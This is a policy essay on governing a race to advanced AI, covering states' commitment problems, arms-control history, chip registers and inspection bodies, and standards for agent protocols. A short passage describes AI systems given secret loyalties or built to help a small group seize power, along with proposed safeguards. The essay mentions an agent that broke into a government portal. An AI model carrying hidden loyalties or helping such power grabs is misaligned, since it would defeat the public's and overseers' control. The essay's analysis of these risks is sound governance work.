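Governments often keep promises because they will need each other's cooperation again. Fearon illustrates an exception with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings does not restrain them, because a dead man cannot retaliate. A state with a decisive lead in AI might have just as little to fear from a state it cheated.

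However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that war over AI is likely: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and the rival may have nuclear weapons. The danger would be greater, according to the paper, if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

### Ways to bind the winner

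**Shared control of inputs.** Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, shows that states avoid war in models like Fearon's if they can bargain over the sources of their strength. The rising state gives up enough of its future power that it can no longer exploit the other. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States agreed to limit its navy, which was on course to overtake Britain's, and scrapped ships it was still building. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that Germany could grow without threatening France.

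AI chips have some of the same advantages as battleships. They are physical, take years of investment to produce, and have a supply chain that runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Washington and Beijing could agree on a ratio of computing power, or build the most advanced AI together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, under a temporary arrangement with fixed voting shares. That project would exclude China.

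But equal numbers of chips would not guarantee equal power. If one side found algorithms ten times as efficient, it would get ten times as much AI from the same chips. Chadefaux acknowledges that states cannot easily hand over knowledge or experience, and that some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, come all at once. Superintelligence could be both hard to hand over and sudden. A joint data centre would also have to be in some country, and that country's army could seize it.

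Each side could receive part of its share before anyone wins. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* suggests allowing foreign governments and their citizens to buy shares in a company developing human-level AI, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. China would then profit from an American success, and the American company would risk losing its Chinese shareholders if it changed the terms.

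Shares are vulnerable because they are claims under the company's national law. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and a government with superintelligence would find it even easier to freeze a rival's shares. A transfer is safer if it consists of assets that the recipient can keep at home and continue to use, such as chips and power stations. But these can also help the recipient build dangerous AI, so if the transfer is too large, the recipient becomes the party that others can't trust.

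**Domestic law.** Congress could require the President to share the benefits of superintelligence, and American courts could hear complaints if the President refused. Fearon notes that leaders can make a promise more credible by arranging to lose political support at home if they break it. Such a law would reassure China during the early stages, while courts and elections still restrained the government. But a later Congress could repeal it, and China could not make a similar promise because it has no independent courts. The law would also be weakest when China most needed it, after the United States gained a decisive advantage, because, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues, AI that gave a state such an advantage abroad would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home.

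**Verifiable AI behaviour.** Governments could give some decisions to AI systems built to carry out the deal, even against their owners' wishes. They might also create a joint military force run by such systems. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some mix of enforcement methods could work. To rely on AI enforcement, each side would need to confirm that the AI it had inspected was the AI in use, and that the other could not retrain or replace it. Developers cannot yet guarantee how their own models will behave, let alone prove it to a rival. A joint force strong enough to punish a superpower would also be a tempting target for capture.

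An agreement can be worth making even if these measures might fail. In the worked example, the weakening state would choose an even split over war if it thought the split had more than a 56% chance of lasting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could promise not to exploit a decisive lead, similarly concludes that a rival sure of American victory and bad faith would be very hard to convince, but a rival with doubts about both might need only modest reassurance.

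The best reason to wait is that future AI might make agreements easier to enforce. In Forethought's example, the gain from a deal falls from 9,800 units to 6,016 when one side's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%. If future AI also raised the chance of the deal holding from 30% to 50%, the later deal would still be slightly better. This assumes that the leader is still willing to sign and that its chance of winning has not risen above 90%.

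### Antarctica, space and the atomic bomb

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised no claims and reserved the right to make their own. The treaty left all these positions as they were, banned new claims and military bases, and let each of the original parties inspect the others' stations.

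The Antarctic Treaty did not settle who could mine. According to Forethought, governments included a review after 30 years partly because they did not know what Antarctica's resources were worth, and this may have made the treaty possible. As mining began to look more realistic, they negotiated rules for it in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify them. In 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining instead. The treaty had given them an established forum for negotiating the ban, although no company had to give up a profitable mine.

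The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 fits the argument better. The United States and the Soviet Union were racing to the Moon, and neither could be sure of getting there first, when both agreed that no state could claim the Moon or any other celestial body as its territory. Two and a half years later, American astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, and Congress declared in law that the flag was not a claim of sovereignty.

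The United States gave up little by keeping that promise, because it had no use for lunar territory. Negotiations over the Moon's resources, which were more valuable, went worse. A 1979 agreement would have required countries to share the benefits of those resources, but the United States, the Soviet Union and China did not join.

The United States already had the atomic bomb when governments discussed how to control it. In March 1946, a group of American officials and scientists proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and the plants that make bomb material, supply nuclear fuel to countries and inspect their facilities. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* describes the plan as radical for its time and attributes its popularity to fear of atomic war, the recent experience of the Second World War and scientists'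 support. It also describes support for such schemes as "tenuous and fleeting" and says secrecy and security concerns could easily undermine it.

Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN in June 1946. He added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under his version, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It refused to support the plan in December and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

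The United States was ahead and offered to share, but the Soviet Union turned the offer down, whereas in the simple version of the argument it is the leader who refuses. The commitment problem helps explain the Soviet refusal. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States kept its bombs. Even after the United States gave them up, its scientists would still have known how to make more. But Stalin might have rejected inspectors and insisted on a bomb under any terms. An earlier offer might have had a better chance. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet government about the project before the bomb was ready, and they refused.

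These cases are only weak evidence for agreeing early. The two successes concerned places with little immediate value, while the failure concerned the most powerful weapon in the world, so low stakes might explain the difference just as well as good timing. AI is already very valuable to both the US and Chinese governments, so an agreement to share it would probably be harder to reach than the treaties on Antarctica and space.

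### Claims on space resources

Space could become far more valuable, because Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the first country or company to build large industries in space could outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. It compares this to Russia, which used better weapons to expand its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and is still powerful largely because of that land.

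The Outer Space Treaty bans national claims to territory but leaves unclear which private uses of resources it allows. A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they extract, and the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles the United States has promoted since 2020, also accept extraction. So a company could perhaps take most of an asteroid's metal without claiming the asteroid.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests several ways to close this gap. States could ban ownership of certain types or quantities of space resources, or require approval from many countries before anyone claims them. These limits could be temporary, or apply only after the space economy reaches a certain size. As a smaller step, any new space law could include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the Solar System or makes claims there. Forethought thinks such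 a clause might meet little resistance now, because governments do not expect rapid expansion into space for decades. For the same reason, it is hard to get anyone to work on the issue.

Temporary limits seem wiser than dividing space up now, because early owners can misjudge what their share is worth. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for shares in state property. Most people, short of money and unfamiliar with shares, sold them cheaply, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Limits on space are also easier to monitor than limits on software, since other countries can see rockets and large structures. But monitoring helps only while those countries are strong enough to object. The United States, which now leads in launching rockets, has the least reason to accept limits.

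### Limits on seizing power at home

The same argument applies within a country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that nearly everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could use AI to take control, those people will have more reason and more power to block restrictions.

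Forethought draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who identify three dangers. Developers could make AI systems loyal to a leader instead of an institution, someone could hide a secret loyalty in a system, or a small group could get exclusive access to AI able to plan and carry out a coup. Proposed safeguards include:

- requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and testing whether it does;
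- buying military AI from several companies, with oversight from more than one branch of government;
- limiting what even senior executives can do with their companies' most powerful systems.

In this case, it is already clearer who will benefit than the argument assumes. A president already commands the armed forces, and the head of a leading AI company already controls its models. Legislators who expect to serve under presidents of both parties, and companies that fear a rival will gain the government's favour, are more likely to support an agreement.

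Domestic limits have a big advantage over international ones because courts, soldiers and officials already exist to enforce them, and no foreign government has to consent. A coup today needs the cooperation of thousands of people, many of whom may refuse. AI that replaced them would remove that obstacle, so the safeguards have to be in place before armies and ministries depend on it. Some safeguards could go into the next military contract.

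They could also make promises to other countries more believable. Chadefaux cites research on how rulers made their commitments credible by giving up power to parliaments and voters. If an American president needed the agreement of Congress and several companies to use the country's most powerful AI, China would have somewhat more reason to believe an American promise to share.

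## Inspection and verification bodies

Checking whether a state has kept a promise to limit AI takes five steps. Governments declare the AI chips and data centres in their territory, and equipment at those sites monitors how the owners use them. Inspectors visit to compare the declarations with what is there. Someone decides whether a state has broken the rules, and other states respond if it has. Each step depends on the ones before it. Inspectors, for example, need a declaration to compare with the chips they find. Findings also deter violations only if other states respond to them.

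Most proposals would track chips rather than software, because software is easy to copy and hide. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies. By comparison, each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

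### What each step requires

A declaration needs little equipment beyond a secure database, but it needs a law that makes companies report. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to list every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and would update the list every 90 days. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into monitored buildings, some of which would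 need extending first.

Monitoring can begin with cameras, seals and meters that record a site's power use and network traffic. The IAEA already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Chips that report their own activity would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop. Retrofitting existing chips might then take one or two years, provided somebody already knows where they are. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

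Inspectors could start visiting data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible with existing methods, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous coverage. The most demanding kind of audit, which would use surprise visits and destructive tests on sample chips to catch deliberate deception, is not yet feasible.

Governments can assemble inspectors quickly if the task is simple. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles. The United States created an inspection agency the next month, and its first inspectors arrived at Soviet sites in July 1988. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left.

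Inspecting AI is harder than monitoring trucks, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult, because inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Inspectors report what they find, but governments usually decide whether it amounts to a breach. At the IAEA, a board of 35 states makes that decision. Thirteen of them have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Such a board needs few staff and hardly any equipment, but its founders have to agree on who sits on it, who can block a decision and who hears an appeal.

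Responding to a violation can take longer than any other step. The IAEA cannot punish anyone, so its board refers serious cases to the UN Security Council. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council first imposed sanctions that December, more than four years after the revelation. Some of that time went to diplomacy that might have worked. Iran still needed years to build a bomb, whereas a forbidden training run could be over in months.

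| Step | Equipment | Trained people | Consent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Secure database | Record-keepers, auditors | Each government, through national law | About 4 months once an agreement is in force |
| Monitoring | Cameras, seals and meters; later, secure chips | Technicians | Host government and site owners | Months for basic equipment; 2 to 5 years or more for secure chips |
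| Inspection | Portable instruments | Inspectors who understand AI | Host government | 6 months to 4 years to set up |
| Finding | Almost none | Analysts, lawyers | All parties, on who decides | Weeks to years per case |
| Response | Depends on the measure | Diplomats, customs officers | Every government that has to act | More than 4 years for Iran |

The low end of the estimated setup time for inspection comes from the US On-Site Inspection Agency, created in 1988, and the high end comes from the four years of preparation for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The range for findings is a guess. Equipment other than secure chips causes little of the delay.

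### How the IAEA got its powers

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA came into being in July 1957, almost thirteen years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect. Countries joined the IAEA largely to get help with nuclear energy, and accepted inspections as a condition of that help. The first inspection rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors. Members extended them to large reactors in 1964 and to plants that process nuclear fuel later in the decade.

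The NPT then required every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks on all its nuclear material. A committee agreed on standard terms for those checks in less than a year. The agency's existing inspectors, instruments and decade of experience probably helped. An AI agency could start the same way, with voluntary visits and technical help, and take on harder duties once governments agreed on limits.

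The IAEA also shows how long an early weakness can last. Its inspectors routinely visited only places that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been inspecting. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and more ways to look for undeclared work.

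Each state chooses whether to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Nearly thirty years after the protocol was adopted, a planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia does not include it, according to *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (Murphy, 2026). The agency's director-general was still satisfied with the inspection terms. Some critics were more worried that the deal would not stop Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium.

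The IAEA is a poor model for AI in one important respect, because the NPT does not oblige the five nuclear-armed states it recognises to accept full inspections. An AI agency with the same rule would exempt the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to inspect. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better guide to how leading powers inspect each other.

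### What a count of arms agreements can show

Most agreements with strong inspections date from a short period. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) sorts 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how states checked compliance. Nearly 40% had no oversight at all. Others provided for consultation or relied on states' own reports, and only the strictest category involved verification. States made 17 agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

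Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", and that such a moment has passed. The counts for each decade cannot establish this, because the end of the Cold War changed trust, military budgets, governments and borders at once. Wan and colleagues also suggest that the most durable inspections came about when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to find out about it. That explanation depends more on fear than on trust, which fits Bennett's conclusion that trust is not essential.

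Verification can continue through a decade without new verified agreements. The United States and Russia signed a treaty in 2002 that had no inspections of its own, but inspectors were still working under an earlier treaty, START I. Dozens of countries brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force in the 2000s. The database also contains only agreements that states made, so it cannot show how often a demand for inspections ended the talks.

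Arms agreements do not always need inspectors. In 1817 Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes, where each could count the other's ships from the shore. The lack of inspection mattered much more for biological weapons. The Soviet Union secretly developed them after joining the 1972 ban, and Wasil and colleagues note that the treaty's own procedures failed to detect this before defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposed system of checks, partly to protect companies' secrets. AI companies would have the same objection to inspectors, and an undeclared data centre, like a germ laboratory, would be harder to detect than a warship.

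New START, one of the two verified agreements from the 2010s, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It expired in February 2026, but inspections had stopped in 2020, when both countries paused them because of COVID-19. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. A joint commission was supposed to resolve problems, but it could act only if both sides agreed, and it had not met since October 2021.

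Little has replaced New START. Soon after it expired, Lewis and Stein discussed a reported informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). President Trump had turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). When the two presidents met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but there were still no negotiations on new limits.

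An American–Chinese inspection deal modelled on New START might be quick to set up, because each country could use its own inspectors, but either government could end it by refusing them visas. A country can also shut out an international agency, as North Korea did when it expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and 2009. But the IAEA kept its staff, records and work in other countries, so it could have returned if North Korea had let it.

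### Four designs for AI

The most useful way to compare proposals for inspecting AI is by what they require before inspections can start. The proposal by Scher and colleagues requires the most. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is less than some models of 2025 used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These thresholds help explain why the proposal limits undeclared clusters to 16 H100s. A cluster that size could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

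Neither Washington nor Beijing would simply believe the other's list of chips, so Scher and colleagues want intelligence services to estimate each country's stock before the treaty takes effect. They also want the two governments to run the treaty through an executive council that approves surprise inspections and acts only by consensus. That seems to let either government block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, stopping a surprise inspection takes a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council.

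Scher and colleagues accept that governments will not agree to any of this yet. They describe a gradual route that begins with joint declarations, early chip tracking and research on verification. Negotiations on limits would come only in the third of six stages.

Under Belfield's proposal, governments would first require risk assessments, better security and reports from domestic data centres. An International AI Agency would then develop from the network of AI safety institutes. It would start by testing models and try inspections later. A separate agreement would give every advanced chip an identity number and list it in a registry, and countries that rejected the agency's rules could not import the best chips.

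Most of these steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened. But the plan dates from September 2024 and relied partly on American reporting rules that President Trump revoked four months later. Losing imports would also be a weak threat against China, because American export controls already restrict its access to the best chips and China is building its own chip industry. Belfield expected the whole structure to take "years or decades".

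*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes rules that depend on what audits find, rather than a fixed ban. Once a project used more than a set amount of computation, safety institutes would examine the model, its security and the company's management, and could order a pause. Companies could carry on if the risks were acceptable.

This requires reliable safety tests, which do not exist yet. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its tests could not certify a system as safe. The institutes would also need the legal power to stop a project, which most of them lack. Experts also disagree about when an audit should be compulsory. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

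Andersson Sundén and colleagues based their design on 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an organisation's inspectors about half the time, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want a new organisation to monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and to send inspectors when something looks wrong.

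Some of the proposed alarms would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful protector. This concern is reasonable, since no state has ever requested a surprise inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But if the system covered 10,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1% of them each month, inspectors would make 1,200 unnecessary visits a year. The IAEA carries out only about 3,000 verification activities of all kinds annually. Setting the alarms well would take a lot of data from normally operating sites, which cooperative companies could start providing before there is a treaty.

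| Proposal | Who checks | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | Estimates of each country's chips; agreement to halt |
| Belfield | National regulators, then an international agency | National reporting rules; identity numbers for chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Network of AI safety institutes | Reliable safety tests; legal power to order a pause |
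| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | New organisation with its own inspectors | Data on power, chip exports and cloud use; tested alarms |

### Whether the chip records can wait

There are good reasons to leave much of the inspection system for later, although future tools may not recover information that nobody kept. Future AI could make verification much better, for example by finding undeclared data centres in satellite images and sales records, or by helping engineers design chips that are hard to tamper with. A register designed today might also record the wrong details.

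The IAEA faced this problem twice in the early 1990s. South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons by the time it joined the NPT in 1991, so inspectors had to work out how much bomb-grade uranium it had ever made. The government opened its sites and the old operating records of its enrichment plant, and by late 1993 the agency had found no sign that anything was missing.

Inspectors suspected that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted, and the fuel rods in its reactor could have helped settle the question. In 1994 North Korea removed the rods in a way that destroyed much of the evidence. Scientists have since developed a method of estimating past plutonium production from a reactor's graphite, which supports the case for waiting for better tools. But using this method would require access that North Korea has not given.

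Records of AI chips are already incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but matched only about three million, or 15% of the total, to specific data centres. It looked only for large sites, and governments could identify many of the other owners. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

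Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, because it uses about ten megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. One with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container. A million missing chips, if each were as powerful as an H100, could fill a hundred sites near the smallest size that satellites can find. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could complete a banned run of 10^24 operations in 28 hours, or one a hundred times larger in about four months. The estimate of what satellites can find comes from a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may find smaller sites, but a government that tries to hide a site could conceal a larger one.

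Better training methods will make hidden chips more useful. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two more years of this, a model that would now take sixteen H100s two years to train would take them under three months. The trend will also quickly make any threshold outdated, so negotiators have little reason to settle exact numbers now.

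The missing records will matter less as old chips wear out. Once a register covers every new chip, inspectors need to find only chips made before it began. The table below shows how quickly that problem would shrink under two invented assumptions, that chip production doubles every year and that every chip works for exactly five years.

| Years the register has run before inspections begin | Older, unrecorded chips still working | Their share of all working chips |
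|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 97% | 48% |
| 2 | 90% | 23% |
| 3 | 77% | 10% |
| 4 | 52% | 3% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

Once a chip register begins, the share of chips that are unrecorded falls quickly, but their number hardly changes at first because most of them are still new. Scher and colleagues argue that the number matters more, since a secret project needs only enough chips for its own training run. Starting the register one or two years before transformative AI would therefore help much less than starting it four or five years before.

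Governments that waited until mid-2028 for AI's help might have an inspection agreement working by mid-2032, based on the earlier estimate of 47 months. If a register of new chips began in January 2027, all the unrecorded chips would have worn out by then. If it began only in mid-2028, there would be more unrecorded chips, and about half of them would still be working. So governments have a strong reason to start the register now, even if they leave much of the treaty's design for later.

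The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the specialised memory that AI chips need, so the United States and a few allies could require these companies and their customers to record where each chip goes without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes ways to check such records abroad, including live video tours that an auditor directs and short-notice requests to return particular chips. American officials could use these methods to enforce export controls and learn which might work for a treaty.

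But China has little reason to cooperate with a register whose first purpose is to keep chips out of China, and an American register would miss most of the chips that Huawei makes, so China would need to keep its own. Neither government would have to show its list to the other yet, because a map of data centres would help spies and anyone planning an attack. Each could give the other a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the list. When inspections began, inspectors could use the code to check whether the list had been changed. The code would not prove that the list had been complete, but a government that left a site off in 2027 could not add it in 2032 without being detected.

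## Technical standards bodies

Two governments can compare their chip registers only if both count chips in the same units. Technical standards bodies routinely settle questions like this. They bring together experts, many from companies, to write rules that anyone may use. Most standards are voluntary until a law or a large customer requires them.

### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, and a committee of those members runs each project. The ISO/IEC procedural rules (2026) set most of the time periods below.

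| Stage | What happens | Time for comments or votes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Working draft | Nominated experts write a text | No set period |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment, in as many rounds as needed | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | National bodies vote again if the text has changed in substance | 8 weeks |

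An enquiry draft passes if two-thirds of the committee members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Before that vote, the committee works by consensus, which under ISO/IEC rules does not require unanimity. The chair must judge whether any important group still opposes a substantial part of the text, and can go ahead even if one does. In the talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, a single state can block a decision. A standards committee can outvote the United States or China, partly because neither has to use the resulting standard.

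ISO offers timetables of 18, 24 and 36 months for developing a standard, starting when members approve the project. ISO automatically drops a project that has not reached the final stage after 36 months, unless the committee gets its one extension of up to a year. A text that is ready to go straight to the enquiry vote can become a standard in about nine months, according to Standards Norway's training course *Opplæringstrinn II*. But IMSM, a consultancy that helps companies adopt ISO standards, says a new standard usually takes about three years.

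AI could speed up standard-setting more than treaty-making. The 36-month timetable for a standard allows about 23 months for drafting and two for translation. If AI cut drafting to two months and made translation instant, the total would fall to 13 months. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because rival companies also use the drafting period to settle their differences.

Standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC can carry legal weight. The European Commission asks them for a standard to support a particular law and reviews the result. If it approves, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Regulators then presume that a company following this *harmonised standard* complies with the matching parts of the law. Other companies can comply in another way, but they have to show that it meets the law's requirements.

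### A law that had to wait

The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that judge whether someone should get a loan. The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asked for these in May 2023, before the Act had passed, because writing standards from scratch can take a long time, as its Joint Research Centre acknowledged.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
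| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | With that deadline missed, the Commission sets a new one of August 2025 |
| October 2025 | With that deadline missed too, CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the high-risk duties |
| 8 July 2026 | The EU adopts a law that delays them |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC announce the first finished standard |
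| 14 October 2026 | The standard takes legal effect |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports the two missed deadlines. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the task's complexity, the need for agreement within an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covered.

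The emergency measures gave up some of that agreement to save time. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the AI Act's deadlines. For systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, the duties moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, they moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the earliest of these duties would have begun. It attributes the delay to late standards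 and to governments that were slow to appoint national regulators.

The European Commission first proposed to start the duties only when standards or other guidance were ready. *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the leasing trade association Leaseurope, describes a transition period after that point, with December 2027 as the latest possible start for the listed uses. The proposal would have spared companies from guessing what the law required, but it would also have given those with experts on the committee an incentive to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but legislators may have to move them again if the other standards are late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the EU only gained time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

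The first standard took legal effect 41 months after the Commission's request, based on the date in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The original plan allowed 23 months for the whole set, and the other standards are still unfinished.

Standards for the most capable systems are further behind. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, the category that includes the leading chatbots. If it did so in January 2027 and the first standard again took 41 months, that standard would take effect in June 2030. Meanwhile, the Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote in under a year. But Meta refused to sign the code, and European Parliament Research points out that following it does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance.

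### Why early choices last

A slow standard can arrive after people have settled on something else, when switching may be very expensive. Internet addresses are a good example.

Version 4 of the Internet Protocol, published in 1981, made each address 32 bits long. That allows about 4.3 billion addresses, which was plenty for a research network. In January 1983 the American military's ARPANET, the main forerunner of the internet, switched to this protocol on a date fixed in advance. It could do so because it had only a few hundred computers and one government department was in charge.

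By the early 1990s, engineers could see that the internet would run out of addresses. In 1995 they published a new version of the Internet Protocol, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses. But a computer that has only a new address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an old address, so anyone who switched alone would lose contact with almost everyone else.

A simple model shows how strong this effect is. Suppose each user values a protocol by the number of people it reaches, and the new protocol makes every connection 20% more valuable. If a share *s* of users has already switched, another user gains by switching only if

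**1.2 × s > 1 − s**

which means that more than 45% must have switched already. Even a protocol that made connections twice as valuable would need a third of users to go first.

Because IPv4 and IPv6 are not directly compatible, networks ran both, which costs more and keeps IPv4 in use. Engineers also found ways for many devices to share one IPv4 address, which made it easier to put off switching. The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011. More than thirty years after IPv6 appeared, only about half of Google's users reach it over IPv6.

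In the 1980s, ISO developed a family of network standards to replace the internet protocols, and from 1990 the US government told its agencies to buy equipment that supported the ISO standards. Most people kept the internet protocols because those already worked. A formal standard with government support can therefore lose to a rougher one that people are already using.

### Protocols for AI agents

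Companies are again ahead of the formal bodies. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets an AI model use outside tools and data. OpenAI adopted it four months later. In that time an ISO committee could have done little more than vote on whether to start a project. In April 2025 Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different companies pass tasks to each other. Anthropic and Google have since handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software.

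This speed left the first version of MCP without a standard way to check who was connecting or what they were allowed to do. Its developers added one in March 2025, and could do so quickly because few people had built on MCP yet. They had also designed MCP so that programs exchange version dates when they connect, to establish which version each supports. This makes a new version much easier to introduce than new internet addresses were. However, a program that accepts old versions may also keep their weaknesses.

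Identification is harder to add later. An A2A agent publishes a description of what it can do and who provides it, but anyone can write a false description, so somebody trusted has to confirm it. A website could then turn away agents that nobody vouches for. If it did so today, it would lose most of the useful agents along with the dangerous ones, and that loss grows as unidentified agents multiply. An identifier would not have stopped the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, since an intruder can leave it out, but an agent without one would look suspicious on a network where all legitimate agents carry one.

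### What to settle now and what to leave

Some technical choices remain useful however capable AI becomes. Terms of measurement are the clearest case. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in fifty tries with a probability of

**1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%**

Two laboratories could correctly report scores of 5% and 92% for the same model. A shared rule on reporting the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the computing power it used would prevent this. Governments also need a common way to count training computation before a limit on it can mean the same thing in two countries.

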